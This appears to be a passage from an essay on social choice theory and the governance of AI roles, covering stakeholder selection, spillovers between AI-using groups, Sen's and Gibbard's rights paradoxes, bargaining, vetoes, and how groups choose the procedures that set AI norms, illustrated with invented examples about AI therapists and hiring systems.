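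Sampling well requires knowing the right population first. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually measure the 45% support for the coursework norm to within about three percentage points. A random sample of insiders would be just as precise but would give a figure of 75%. Asking more people would not help decide whose opinion should count.

The same choice can disappear into software. Conitzer and colleagues describe a method in which a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then combines the predictions for N imaginary people chosen to represent the stakeholders:

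score of answer y to prompt x = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

Here f₁ to f_N describe the imaginary people, ψ predicts each one's rating, and W combines the ratings. Whoever picks the list decides whose views count. In the coursework example, if W follows the majority, the model will favour the norm when insiders make up more than half of the list and oppose it when they make up less.

An open invitation to comment leaves that choice to whoever has the time and interest to reply. In a larger version of the example, there are 4,000 insiders and 6,000 outsiders, with opinions divided as before. If 10% of insiders reply but only 2% of outsiders do, the school receives 520 replies, of which 330, or 63%, support the norm. Because insiders reply at five times the rate of outsiders, the invitation in effect gives each insider five times the weight of an outsider.

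That isn't always a fault. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that when people with little at stake don't vote, an equal vote can come close to a proportional one. If the insiders had five times as much at stake, the replies would be a fair guide. A developer who relies on an open consultation should therefore find out why people didn't reply. Some may not care, but others may have a lot at stake and never have heard about it, and the people an AI system affects without ever using it are likely to be in the second group.

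### Who counts as a stakeholder

Technology designers face a version of the boundary problem. In value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into a system from the start, a stakeholder is anyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it. That could include everyone on Earth, so designers pick "key" stakeholders, largely at their own discretion.

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test the definition on a system that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison counts as a stakeholder, because his income rises if the system overestimates the risk and judges send more people to prison. A legislator might not count, because she neither uses the system nor feels its effects. To rule out any effect on the legislator, they imagine an alien who lives several light years away and has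 been legitimately elected by the people of Earth to make policy for them. No system on Earth can affect this legislator, but it seems odd to say that the designers needn't listen to it.

One proposal is to count the agreement of people to whom the system owes a moral or contractual obligation. This includes the elected alien and excludes the prison owner, though only because he isn't a paying client. If his company bought the system, the contract would presumably qualify him. Somebody also has to judge who has a moral claim, whereas anyone can check who has a contract, so a developer who adopted this definition could easily end up listening mostly to its customers.

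Ajmani and colleagues also try adding a rule that puts systemically marginalised people first. When the prison owner and a previously convicted man from a racial minority want different things, the rule gives the designer a stated reason to side with the second. Some people will reject the rule, but they can see what it is and argue against it. They can't do that with an unexplained list of key stakeholders, and they should be most suspicious of such a list when the organisation that wrote it also profits from the result.

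### A seat without power

Even fairly chosen stakeholders may have no power. Arrhenius suggests that a person has influence over a choice between A and B if, for some possible combination of everyone's preferences, the group chooses A if and only if she prefers it. By this test, people whom a company consults about its AI assistant have no formal influence if the company may ignore every answer. Utah's medical licensing board was in a similar position over the prescription pilot, because it could only advise. Members of a random sample would have formal influence if the company promised in advance to adopt any principle that, say, two thirds of them supported.

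A vote doesn't guarantee influence either. A committee on AI therapy might give two votes each to a regulator, a licensing board and a group of developers, and one vote to a patients' representative. A majority is four of the seven votes. Any two members with two votes each can reach it without the patients' representative, but one of them and the representative together have only three, so the representative's vote can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the same arithmetic to show that votes and power differ, though they add that the difference becomes small in large electorates.

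### States and the federal government

In the United States, legal authority over AI roles is divided between the states and the federal government. States license health professions, so Illinois could reserve therapy for humans and Utah could try out AI prescribing. The federal government regulates drugs and medical devices, and valid federal law overrides state law where they conflict. Utah's pilot therefore also depended on the federal drug regulator not intervening.

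People's stakes in a decision give some guidance about which level of government should make it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that decisions affecting one area belong to the people who live there, and that decisions with worldwide consequences call for some kind of world government. Illinois has a good claim to decide who treats patients there, but its claim is weaker if a developer trains one model for the whole country and would have to change it everywhere to comply.

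Suppose there are ten states of equal size. In four of them, 80% of people want to ban AI therapists, and in the other six, 35% do, so national support for a ban is 53%. If each state decides for itself, four ban AI therapists and six permit them, and 71% of people live under the rule they prefer, compared with 53% if the nation decides.

This is an advantage for the states, but it doesn't settle who has jurisdiction, because each level of government would again confirm its own authority. People who want the ban to apply as widely as possible would prefer a national decision, and they would win a national vote on who decides by 53 to 47. If each state had one vote instead, the states would keep the decision for themselves by six to four.

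The 71% also depends on each state's rule applying only within that state. If people in the four states with bans can use an app from one of the other six, the bans have little effect, and only the 47% who oppose a ban get the rule they want. If the developer finds it cheaper to sell one version that satisfies the strictest state, the ban in effect applies in all ten states, including the six where most voters opposed it.

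## Handling effects on people outside the role

A state can ban AI therapists, but its residents may still use an app based in a neighboring state. If one school lets its AI tutor help with coursework, students at other schools find it harder to win a university place. Such effects on people who have no say in a role's norms are called spillovers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that groups that disagree can each run their own system without much harm if the effects on outsiders are small. When those effects are large, they warn that groups could harm one another until everyone is worse off, or some could gain at the expense of the rest. They hope that people will negotiate at least enough to avoid the worst outcomes. The case for role-based alignment is therefore strongest for self-contained roles, so its overall strength depends partly on how common those roles are.

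### How many roles are self-contained

An AI system that suggests recipes or practises Spanish with its user affects almost nobody else, while one that screens job applicants or sets rents directly affects outsiders. Systems that help their users compete are harder to classify because each outsider loses only a little.

Ten equally good applicants compete for one job, so each has a 10% chance. One of them uses an AI system to write her CV, which helps her as much as a second ticket would in a lottery where everyone else has one. She now holds 2 of 11 tickets, so her chance rises to 18.2% and each rival's falls to 9.1%. Each rival loses less than one percentage point, but the nine losses add up to her gain. If all ten applicants pay for a subscription and use the system, each has a 10% chance again.

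A spillover can seem negligible to each person it affects and still add up to cancel the user's entire benefit. AI systems that coach people for competitive exams, write advertisements or negotiate prices all have this effect to some degree. Most also do some good at nobody's expense, as when a tutor's students learn chemistry.

Whether a role is self-contained also depends on what counts as an effect on outsiders. If a neighbour's disapproval counts, hardly any role is self-contained. Even if only material losses count, most roles with a lot of money at stake, such as hiring, lending and selling, are probably not self-contained.

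### Sen's theorem on rights and unanimity

One simple way to handle spillovers is to let each group settle the norms of its own role, and to step in only when everyone would prefer something else. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that these two principles can conflict. The theorem keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and weak Pareto, but applies them to choosing an option instead of ranking them all. Weak Pareto then means that society must not choose an option if everybody prefers another that is available. Sen adds minimal liberalism, under which at least two people each have a private matter to decide, such as the colour of their walls or whether they sleep on their back or belly, even if a majority would like to interfere. For each of them there is a pair of options that differ only in that matter, and society must not choose the one that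 person likes less while the other is available.

No procedure meets all three conditions. The best-known illustration involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads it, the prude won't and the acquaintance will, although both would prefer the prude to read it instead.

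Some escapes from Arrow's theorem don't work here because, as Mishra points out, Sen's theorem assumes neither independence of irrelevant alternatives nor a fully consistent ranking. A health ministry that only needs to choose one role scheme, without ranking the others, could still face the conflict.

Republican political theorists such as Philip Pettit think of freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this account of freedom faces a version of the same paradox, and that restricting the preferences people may hold does not easily resolve it.

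### CV-writing and screening

Suppose applicants settle the norms for an AI system that writes CVs, and employers settle the norms for one that screens them. Under a restrained norm, the CV-writing AI describes the applicant's record plainly. Under an aggressive one, it tailors every line to the job advertisement and sends out hundreds of applications. A restrained screening AI passes every plausible CV to a person, while an aggressive one rejects most of them on slight evidence.

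The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| CV-writing AI | Screening AI | Applicants | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | Restrained | 6 | 6 |
| Aggressive | Restrained | 8 | 1 |
| Restrained | Aggressive | 1 | 8 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 3 | 3 |

Applicants do better with an aggressive CV-writing AI whether employers choose a restrained screening AI (8 rather than 6) or an aggressive one (3 rather than 1). Employers also do better with an aggressive screening AI whatever applicants choose. But both sides prefer the outcome where both AIs are restrained to the one where both are aggressive.

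If both AIs are restrained, applicants, who have jurisdiction over the CV-writing AI, prefer to make it aggressive. Employers, who have jurisdiction over the screening AI, then make it aggressive too. Both sides would now prefer mutual restraint, so the unanimity rule leads back to the start. If only the screening AI is aggressive, applicants would use their jurisdiction to make the CV-writing AI aggressive as well. Together, the two jurisdictions and the unanimity rule therefore rule out every option.

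In practice the norms wouldn't cycle. Each side would exercise its jurisdiction, nobody would have the authority to enforce the preference they share, and both systems would stay aggressive. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but that model may understate the problem because it treats each side as a single decision-maker. Real applicants also compete with one another, which makes restraint even harder.

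Defenders of role-based alignment have a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, criticise Sen's account of rights, in which a right requires society to avoid certain outcomes. They think many rights are better described by what people may do. If two people freely choose their own shirts, nobody has violated either one's right to choose, even if one dislikes the combination. Jurisdiction over a role fits this description well, because applicants may choose a norm for the CV-writing AI but nobody has promised them a particular result.

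So the two jurisdictions are consistent after all, but applicants and employers still end up with 3 each when they could have had 6.

Pattanaik and Xu add that a right can lose much of its value if others may punish people for using it. A worker's right to choose his religion means little if his employer can fire him for his choice. Likewise, applicants would gain little from their jurisdiction if the screening AI rejected everyone who had used a CV-writing system. Employers and applicants might disagree about whether that is fair screening or retaliation, and neither group has jurisdiction over the question.

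Sen blamed the unanimity rule, and thought it was unsound to apply the rule without asking why people agree. The prude and his acquaintance agree only because each is meddling in the other's reading. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reconstructs Sen's solution, which requires at least one person to ask society to ignore any of his preferences that conflict with other people's rights. If either man does this, the acquaintance gets the book.

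The same solution works badly in hiring. If applicants asked society to ignore their preference for mutual restraint, the outcome would be mutual aggression. Their preference isn't meddlesome, because the screening AI affects them. Sen's solution suits people who are too interested in each other's private lives, but not people affected by spillovers.

### Rights that conflict without unanimity

Allan Gibbard found that rights can conflict even if nobody appeals to unanimity. Suppose the CV-writing AI can emphasise either skills or experience, and the screening AI can look mainly for either. Applicants want the two norms to match, because their CVs then do well. Employers want the norms to differ, because they learn less about an applicant from a CV written to suit the screening criterion.

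If both systems favour skills, employers switch the screening AI to experience. Applicants then switch the CV-writing AI to experience, employers switch back to skills, and applicants follow. Each switch is a legitimate use of one side's jurisdiction, and after four switches both systems favour skills again.

Suzumura explains when this can happen. Each right lets someone decide between a pair of options. If some of these pairs form a closed loop, and no one person has the right to decide every pair in it, the rights conflict for some preferences. Without such a loop, the rights never conflict with one another, although they may still conflict with unanimity.

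Gibbard also examined a weaker kind of right, which protects a person's choice only if they would make it whatever everyone else did. This weaker right removes the conflict over skills and experience, because each side's choice there depends on the other's. It leaves the conflict over restraint and aggression, because both sides prefer aggression whatever the other does. Gibbard proved that even these weaker rights can conflict with unanimity.

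A rule about timing would end the conflict over skills and experience, but whoever settled their norm last would get their way. Employers could also pick the screening criterion at random for each vacancy so that applicants couldn't tailor their applications to it, though applicants might reasonably object to being judged that way.

### When separate norms beat a uniform one

A single body with authority over everyone could end these conflicts by choosing the norms itself. The usual argument against this is the economist Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem. Letting each community choose its own level of a public good is at least as good as imposing one level on all of them, if there are no spillovers between communities and no savings from acting on a larger scale.

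To see what spillovers change, imagine two communities that each set a norm for how strict an AI companion should be with teenagers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first community's ideal is 2 and the second's is 8. Each loses the squared distance between its own norm and its ideal. Because the teenagers mix, it also loses k times the squared distance between the other community's norm and its own ideal. If x₁ and x₂ are the two norms, the losses are

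L₁ = (x₁ − 2)² + k(x₂ − 2)²

L₂ = (x₂ − 8)² + k(x₁ − 8)²

With separate norms, each community chooses its ideal and loses 36k. With a uniform norm of 5, each loses 9 + 9k. Separate norms are therefore better when 36k is less than 9 + 9k, or k is below one third.

A planner could also choose the norms that minimize L₁ + L₂, which are x₁ = (2 + 8k)/(1 + k) and x₂ = (8 + 2k)/(1 + k). Each community then loses 36k/(1 + k).

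| k | Loss with separate norms | Loss with a uniform norm | Loss when weighing both | Norms when weighing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 and 8 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 6 | 3 and 7 |
| 1/3 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 3.5 and 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 12 | 4 and 6 |
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 5 and 5 |

A planner who weighs both communities' losses always does at least as well as one who follows either of the other two approaches, because the planner can still choose separate or uniform norms when either is best.

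The threshold of one third doesn't depend on how far apart the ideals are, but it does assume that losses grow with the square of distance. If losses grew in proportion to distance, separate norms would be better whenever k was below 1. Anyone using such a threshold needs to know how quickly losses grow as well as how large the spillover is.

Adding L₁ to L₂ compares one community's loss with another's, which Arrow's framework does not allow. This hardly matters in the table, because both communities prefer the weighed norms to separate ones whenever there is a spillover. But spillovers often run mainly one way. If the strict community has a k of 0.5 and the lax community doesn't care what the strict one does, separate norms give the lax community a loss of 0 and the strict one a loss of 18. The planner would move the lax community's norm from 2 to 4, raising its loss to 4 and cutting the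 strict community's to 8. The total falls from 18 to 12, but only the strict community benefits, so the planner has to judge that its gain of 10 outweighs the lax community's loss of 4.

This is a small version of the weighted sum that role-based alignment rejects for humanity as a whole. It covers only two communities and one norm, so the planner needs much less information. But the strict community has a reason to misreport its k. If it claims that its k is 1, the planner moves the lax norm to 5, and the strict community's true loss falls from 8 to 4.5.

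People may also honestly disagree about how likely a spillover is. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who must follow any preference that everyone shares. Under fairly general assumptions, the planner must give somebody's preferences no weight unless there is one set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. This holds even when people disagree only slightly.

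The planner could avoid this by discounting some unanimous agreements. Applicants and employers might both support a new screening norm because each expects to gain while the other loses. They can't both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to adopt the norm.

### Harm limits within each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make protecting outsiders part of the role. An assistant should promote its user's interests only in ways that avoid harming or endangering others, a limit they compare to John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Applying this limit requires someone to define harm.

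Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, explains that Mill's principle depends on distinguishing people's interests from their preferences. A group may then do whatever its members agree on, as long as it doesn't damage outsiders' interests. If every preference counted as an interest, any outsider could block the group by objecting, and the principle would require unanimous agreement.

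Green also proves that the two principles can coincide even when interests and preferences differ. Among other conditions, people must care only about how well things go for themselves and others, and they must not oppose a change that leaves their own interests intact and that everyone else accepts. A harm limit gives a group no extra freedom in such a society. It is more useful where people are meddlesome, for example where they object to AI companions that they would never use or notice.

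In hiring, harm could be defined quite narrowly, perhaps as false statements in CVs and rejections for reasons unrelated to the job. Existing laws on fraud and discrimination would supply much of that definition. But if applicants defined harm for the CV-writing AI and employers defined it for the screening AI, each group would have a reason to leave out harms its own AI might do to others, so the definition should come from a body that answers to both groups.

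A definition like this would rule out an aggressive norm that relied on lying, but it would not stop the CV-writing AI from sending hundreds of truthful applications. Mill accepted that the winners of a competition benefit from the losers' disappointment, and he did not think this was a reason to stop them.

Another way to limit jurisdiction is to compare how well off people are. Suzumura considers a rule under which a right lapses unless using it would improve the position of whoever is worst off. Suppose applicants' and employers' scores share a scale. If either side abandons mutual restraint, the lowest score falls from 6 to 1, so its right to do so lapses. If one side is already aggressive, the other may become aggressive too, because the lowest score then rises from 1 to 3. Unanimity rules out mutual aggression, leaving mutual restraint as the only outcome.

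Suzumura's result shows that comparing people's welfare can help a good deal with Sen's paradox, which Sen had doubted. Someone has to judge that an employer with a score of 1 is worse off than an applicant with a score of 6, but nobody has to add scores or consider anyone outside hiring.

For a general-purpose assistant, both approaches need a much broader judgement, because nearly everyone has a stake in at least one of its tasks.

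### Compensation and bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often deal with spillovers by bargaining if everyone knows who has which rights and bargaining costs little. Suppose the losses in the example with a one-way spillover are sums of money. If the lax community has the right to set its own norm, the strict community can pay it to move from 2 to 4. The strict community gains 10 and the lax one loses 4, so any payment between 4 and 10 benefits both.

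If the strict community instead has the right to insist on 8 in both places, the lax community starts with a loss of 36 and will pay to bring its own norm down to 4. That change gains the lax community 32 and loses the strict community 8, so both communities can accept any payment between 8 and 32. The norm ends up at 4 in both cases because the total loss is lowest there, but the lax community now makes a payment, whereas in the earlier case it received between 4 and 10.

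Bargaining therefore produces the norm without a planner, but somebody still has to set the baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to an "originally fair bargaining position", but they don't try to settle what that position is. For a single spillover, setting the baseline is a narrow judgement about who may do what without paying, though it can still be contentious. Bargaining also favours the rich, who can offer more money to avoid the same harm.

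Applicants and employers could agree on mutual restraint without any payment, since each side would gain 3. But the agreement would be hard to reach and keep. If 50 employers all had to sign and each was 95% likely to, the chance that all would sign would be about 8%. Every employer that signed would then have a reason to break the agreement, so someone would have to inspect the screening systems.

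Some people also doubt that everyone should be free to bargain their rights away. Suzumura discusses Gibbard's example of two men, each choosing the colour of his bedroom walls. One likes white walls and the other yellow, but each cares more about the other man's walls than about his own. Under Gibbard's approach, they give up their rights and each sleeps in a room whose colour he dislikes, which Suzumura finds hard to accept.

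In that example, as in hiring, each side cares more about the other's choice than about its own. Yet it seems sensible for employers to give up aggressive screening in return for plainer CVs, because the other side's norm affects their work and not just their feelings. Whoever enforces such agreements may need to distinguish interests from preferences, as a harm limit also requires.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when no bargain can benefit everyone, people may still accept one that compensates those it harms. Compensation works best when the harm is easy to see and price. It is harder to compensate an applicant whom a screening AI wrongly rejected, because she may never learn of the mistake, and even if she does, nobody can be certain she would have got the job.

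### Vetoes for outsiders

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of a veto. Most people, if asked, may well say they would enjoy an AI system that can produce copyrighted stories. But copyright holders could still have the power to refuse, either because respecting others means taking their ownership claims seriously, or because everyone would favour such a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Copyright law already identifies most of the holders, so the judgement is fairly narrow.

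For other roles, somebody has to decide which outsiders get a veto and what happens when one of them uses it. The all-affected principle would give a veto to almost everybody. Suppose employers and applicants can veto changes to each other's norms. If the screening AI and the CV-writing AI both start out restrained, each side will block the other's move to aggression, and both AIs will stay restrained. But if the CV-writing AI is already aggressive and the screening AI isn't, applicants have their favourite outcome and will veto any change to the screening AI.

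Vetoes can also contradict one another. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies rules under which society may rank certain options above others only with everyone's consent. For example, novelists and illustrators might consider four norms for an AI system that imitates their work. Two protective norms, a ban and individual licences, forbid imitation without permission. Two permissive norms allow it, one in return for a levy and the other for a credit. Society may rank a permissive norm above a protective one only if both groups consent.

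| | Novelists | Illustrators |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Levy | Credit |
| Second | Ban | Licences |
| Third | Credit | Levy |
| Worst | Licences | Ban |

Both groups prefer the levy to the ban, so the levy ranks higher. The ban ranks above the credit because the novelists refuse consent. Both groups prefer the credit to licences, so the credit ranks higher. Licences rank above the levy because the illustrators refuse consent. These rankings form a cycle, so every option ranks below another.

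Curello and Sinander find that consent rules avoid trouble like this only under strict conditions, though some natural rules meet them. They compare this result to Sen's. One way to meet the conditions is to protect a single default. If only the ban is protected, every norm that both groups prefer to it ranks above it and every other norm ranks below it, so the vetoes can't produce a cycle. The drawback is that one group can keep the ban in place however much the other dislikes it.

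### A common minimum standard

A minimum standard leaves each group free to set its own norm as long as the norm is strict enough. In the one-way spillover example, a minimum of 4 would produce the same norms as bargaining. The lax community would move from 2 to 4 and the strict one would stay at 8. But the lax community would lose 4 without receiving any payment, so it would have good reason to vote against the standard.

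In the hiring example, a standard that prohibited both kinds of aggression would raise each side's score from 3 to 6, so both could support it. Each would still prefer a standard that applied only to the other. Minimum safety standards are therefore a more realistic hope when groups harm each other than when only one group harms the other.

Somebody with authority over both roles has to set the minimum standard, but they don't have to rank every possible norm. If the standard is a single number, people's preferences over it may well be single-peaked, and majority voting then gives a consistent result. But if it has several parts, such as how many CVs a person must read and how many applications an applicant may send, majority cycles can return.

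The standard also has to start on the same day for both sides. If it applied to the screening AI first, the CV-writing AI would still be aggressive and employers would have a score of 1, which is worse for them than having no standard.

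## Choosing the procedure that settles these questions

A minimum standard for hiring needs a body with authority over both roles. That body needs a procedure for making decisions, and so does a ministry choosing a role scheme. People who can see that different procedures will produce different results will disagree about which one to use, and they need a further procedure to settle it. Deciding who may vote leads to a similar regress, but the regress of procedures remains even if everyone accepts the list of voters.

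### When the regress ends

The 40 patients, 35 clinicians and 25 payers are choosing among schemes for AI therapists (X), assistants for clinicians (Y) and wellness support (Z). Patients rank the schemes X, Z, Y, clinicians Y, X, Z, and payers Z, Y, X.

X wins with 40 votes if the rule is to pick the scheme with the most first choices. A runoff eliminates Z, and the payers' votes then give Y a 60 to 40 win over X. Suppose the ministry lets people vote on which of these two rules to use. The 60 people who prefer Y to X will vote for the runoff. The two rules give the same result when there are only two options, so the runoff wins whichever rule the ministry uses to count those votes, and the regress ends after one step.

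Later research on procedural choice examines when the regress converges like this, with every rule under consideration leading to the same result, because it doesn't always. Suppose someone proposes a third rule, a knockout in which X meets Y and the winner meets Z. Y beats X by 60 to 40, and Z then beats Y by 65 to 35. The three rules now produce three different schemes, so people rank the rules as they rank the schemes. Each rule therefore selects itself, provided the knockout takes the rules in the same order as their schemes. The same thing happens at every higher level.

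The order of a knockout is easy to rig, but better-regarded rules can get stuck too. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters and four options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | C, A, B, D |
| 6 | D, B, A, C |

A wins under the Borda rule, B beats every rival head to head, C wins a runoff and D has the most first choices. If these voters use any one of these four rules to choose among the four rules, that rule wins.

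In practice, most people have no opinion beyond the first level or two. Many patients have a view on whether AI should give therapy, fewer on whether a licensing board should decide, and hardly any on what majority should be needed to replace the board. This ends the regress, but it doesn't make the result fair, because the few people who do care about the higher levels, such as lobbyists and officials, can settle them with little opposition.

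### Rules that would reject themselves

It seems reasonable to want a rule that would at least choose itself when used to choose between rules. Many rules fail this test. Suppose two members of a three-person board rank five schemes A, B, C, D, E, and the third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. The Borda rule, which gives four points for first place, three for second and so on down to none for last, picks B with 9 points, against 8 for A. Now the board uses the Borda rule to decide whether to keep it or let the first member decide everything. The first member would pick A, which two of the three members prefer to B, so the Borda rule selects dictatorship by the first member instead of itself.

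Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that this weakness is general. Among rules that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships pass his test of self-selection. To pass, a rule must choose itself, whatever the voters' rankings and whatever finite set of rivals it faces, for at least one way of breaking ties between rules that produce the same option. He assumes that voters know what each rule would produce and care only about that.

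The test is so demanding because a rule that passes it can never change its winner when losing schemes are removed. Suppose a rule picks scheme A from a long list. Take any shorter list that includes A and, for each other scheme on it, find a rival rule that would have picked that scheme from the long list. Voters then rank the original rule and its rivals just as they rank the schemes on the short list. If the original rule chooses itself, it must also pick A from the short list. This requirement is close to Arrow's independence condition, and the rest of the proof also resembles his, with decisive groups shrinking until one person remains.

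Koray's theorem is alarming only if its test is fair. Koray and Slinko concluded that the test was too strict to be useful, because it makes a rule compete with rivals that no society would consider. They therefore restrict the rivals. In their main example, a constitution admits only rules that never pick a scheme if everyone prefers another. With at least three voters, dictatorships still pass, and so does one other kind of rule, which removes every scheme that is worse for everybody than some alternative and then picks the remaining scheme that a particular voter likes least.

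This "antidictatorship" would be a strange way to govern AI therapy, but its result is efficient and depends on everyone's rankings. Suppose one patient, one clinician and one payer use it, with the payer as antidictator. All three schemes survive the first step, since each is somebody's favourite, and X wins because the payer likes it least. But if the payer pretends to rank the schemes Z, X, Y, the rule picks Y, which she prefers to X.

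Shortening the list of rival rules further does help. Koray and Slinko's theorem assumes that, for any set of rankings, each scheme the constitution allows is one that some available rule would pick. So the theorem doesn't cover a ministry that permits only two ways of counting votes, and the runoff in the first example did choose itself, but someone first had to decide which two to permit.

The theorems also assume that voters care only about results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy that instead assumes people judge rules for their own sake and may object to dictatorship even when it would benefit them. People presumably care about both the results and the rules themselves.

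Dietrich, in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, suggests a way for a group to decide without first agreeing on a procedure. Each person names the procedure she thinks is right, and this counts as one vote for the option that procedure would select. The group adopts the option with the most votes. Suppose 45 of the 100 people in the mental health example believe in counting first choices, 30 in runoffs and 25 in the Borda rule. Counting first choices and the Borda rule both select X, so X wins with 70 votes.

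Dietrich's method respects people's views about fairness, and it works best when several procedures happen to produce the same result. But it is also a procedure, so anyone who rejects it can restart the regress. People might also name whichever procedure produces their favourite scheme. If everyone can find one, the method becomes a count of first choices.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) uses a less demanding test, which is whether a group would keep a voting rule if it used that rule to vote on replacing it. In the model, the group decides between the status quo and a change, which needs a quota of s votes to pass. Each voter knows how likely she is to favour a change, but not yet whether she will, and she wants the quota that gives her the best chance of getting her way. A quota of s votes is self-stable if, for each alternative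 quota, fewer than s voters prefer the alternative.

If an odd number of voters are all equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota, even if each of them favours change only 1% of the time. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

Voters who differ in how likely they are to support a change may not keep majority rule. Suppose a ten-member medical board will vote on whether to give AI a new task. Six enthusiasts each have a 99% chance of supporting it, and four sceptics each have a 1% chance. The enthusiasts' favourite quota, meaning the number of votes needed to approve the task, is four. If exactly four members support the task, they are almost certainly enthusiasts, so any given enthusiast has about a two in three chance of being among them. If exactly three do, her chance is just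 under half. By similar reasoning, the sceptics' favourite quota is eight.

Suppose the board starts with simple majority, which takes six votes. The enthusiasts can lower the quota to four, but the sceptics then need only four votes to raise it to eight. The enthusiasts then lack the votes to lower it again. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable here, so the board may end up with a quota that most of its members dislike.

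Some groups have no self-stable quota. In a group of five where three people have a 50% chance of favouring change, one has a 37.5% chance and the last has 18.75%, the first three will lower the quota from three to two. The other two can then raise it back to three.

Barberà and Jackson's remedy is a separate quota for changing the ordinary quota. If ordinary decisions need a simple majority and changing that rule needs unanimity, the arrangement is self-stable whatever the voters' probabilities. Requiring two thirds to change the rule is not always enough, because on a board of 11 enthusiasts and five sceptics, the enthusiasts can still lower the ordinary quota.

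These results apply to decisions with two options, such as whether AI may renew prescriptions. They don't cover a choice among three options, where majority voting can cycle even if everyone accepts the quota. Barberà and Jackson also take the regress only one step, so a group could still ask what majority should be able to change the unanimity requirement.

Their model does give a good reason to settle procedures early. Once people know which side they are on, a vote on the quota is pointless, because those who want to lower it so that their proposal will pass are the same people who were too few to pass the proposal. A health ministry will find it easier to agree on a procedure before a company applies for a new AI role than afterwards.

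### Conferring rights first

A group might instead decide only who controls what, and leave the norms to the people it puts in control. The closest formal counterparts to allocating jurisdictions over AI roles are the two-stage models of Pattanaik and Suzumura and of Suzumura and Yoshihara, in which society confers rights and people then use them.

In the hiring example, the outcome depends heavily on the first stage. If applicants and employers may each set the norms of their own AI, both choose aggressive norms and score 3 each, although they would score 6 each if both chose restraint. Suppose society instead gives each side the right to sign a conditional pledge. If both sign, both AIs must be restrained, and if either refuses, both stay aggressive.

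| | Employers sign | Employers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants sign | 6 each | 3 each |
| Applicants refuse | 3 each | 3 each |

Once both sides have signed, neither can gain by withdrawing. Nobody is bound without their consent, and preferences haven't changed. Both sides refusing is also an equilibrium, because one signature has no effect without the other, but signing can't leave either side worse off.

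In 2006 Suzumura and Yoshihara gave conditions under which society can choose a liberal system of rights that works with all possible preferences over outcomes. Their 2008 result also requires efficiency and an equilibrium.

The equilibrium requirement is demanding. When applicants and employers disagreed over skills and experience, letting each side choose freely left someone with a reason to switch. So a system of rights that works for disputes over restraint and aggression can fail in other disputes.

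The result does not restrict how people rank outcomes, but it does depend on how they rank systems of rights. If people valued those systems only for the outcomes they produce, a cycle over outcomes could reappear. A ministry that wants to rely on the result would therefore need evidence that people hold suitable views about rights, for instance that they would let clinicians settle clinical standards even when they expect to dislike some of those standards. Agreement on such a principle could make the first stage much easier, but a survey that asked only which AI therapy service people wanted would not reveal it.

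### Unanimous agreement

Contractualists, who justify norms by the agreement of the people living under them, have a different answer to the regress. If everyone accepts a proposal, nobody is left to complain about the procedure. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative.

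Unanimity avoids Arrow's result by giving everyone a veto and leaving options such as X, Y and Z unranked, so the group may be unable to change anything. If n groups each accept a proposal independently with probability q, the chance that all of them accept is qⁿ. When q is 0.9, this chance is 0.35 for 10 groups and 0.12 for 20. For 20 groups to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to be almost 97% likely to accept.

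Real groups aren't independent, and they can revise a proposal that fails. If all ten groups tended to like or dislike the same proposals, the chance of agreement could be as high as 0.9. If they could try three separate proposals, each with an independent 0.35 chance of agreement, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. With 20 groups, this falls to 32%. Negotiators should do better by changing whatever the objectors disliked, although each concession may upset somebody else.

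The status quo also affects which agreements people reach. For simple cases, Levine and colleagues propose measuring the ideal agreement by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement. The table shows this product for the three schemes, using the earlier invented scores for patients, clinicians and payers, in that order.

| Scheme | Scores | Product if everyone starts at 0 | Product if they start at 0, 4.5 and 2.5 |
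|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 5, 3 | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Y | 1, 6, 5 | 1 × 6 × 5 = 30 | 1 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 |
| Z | 4, 3, 6 | 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 | Clinicians refuse |

X wins easily when all three groups start at 0, but Y wins when clinicians and payers already do fairly well without an agreement, even though nobody has changed their view of any scheme. Patients without care have nothing to fall back on, so they have the least power to insist on X.

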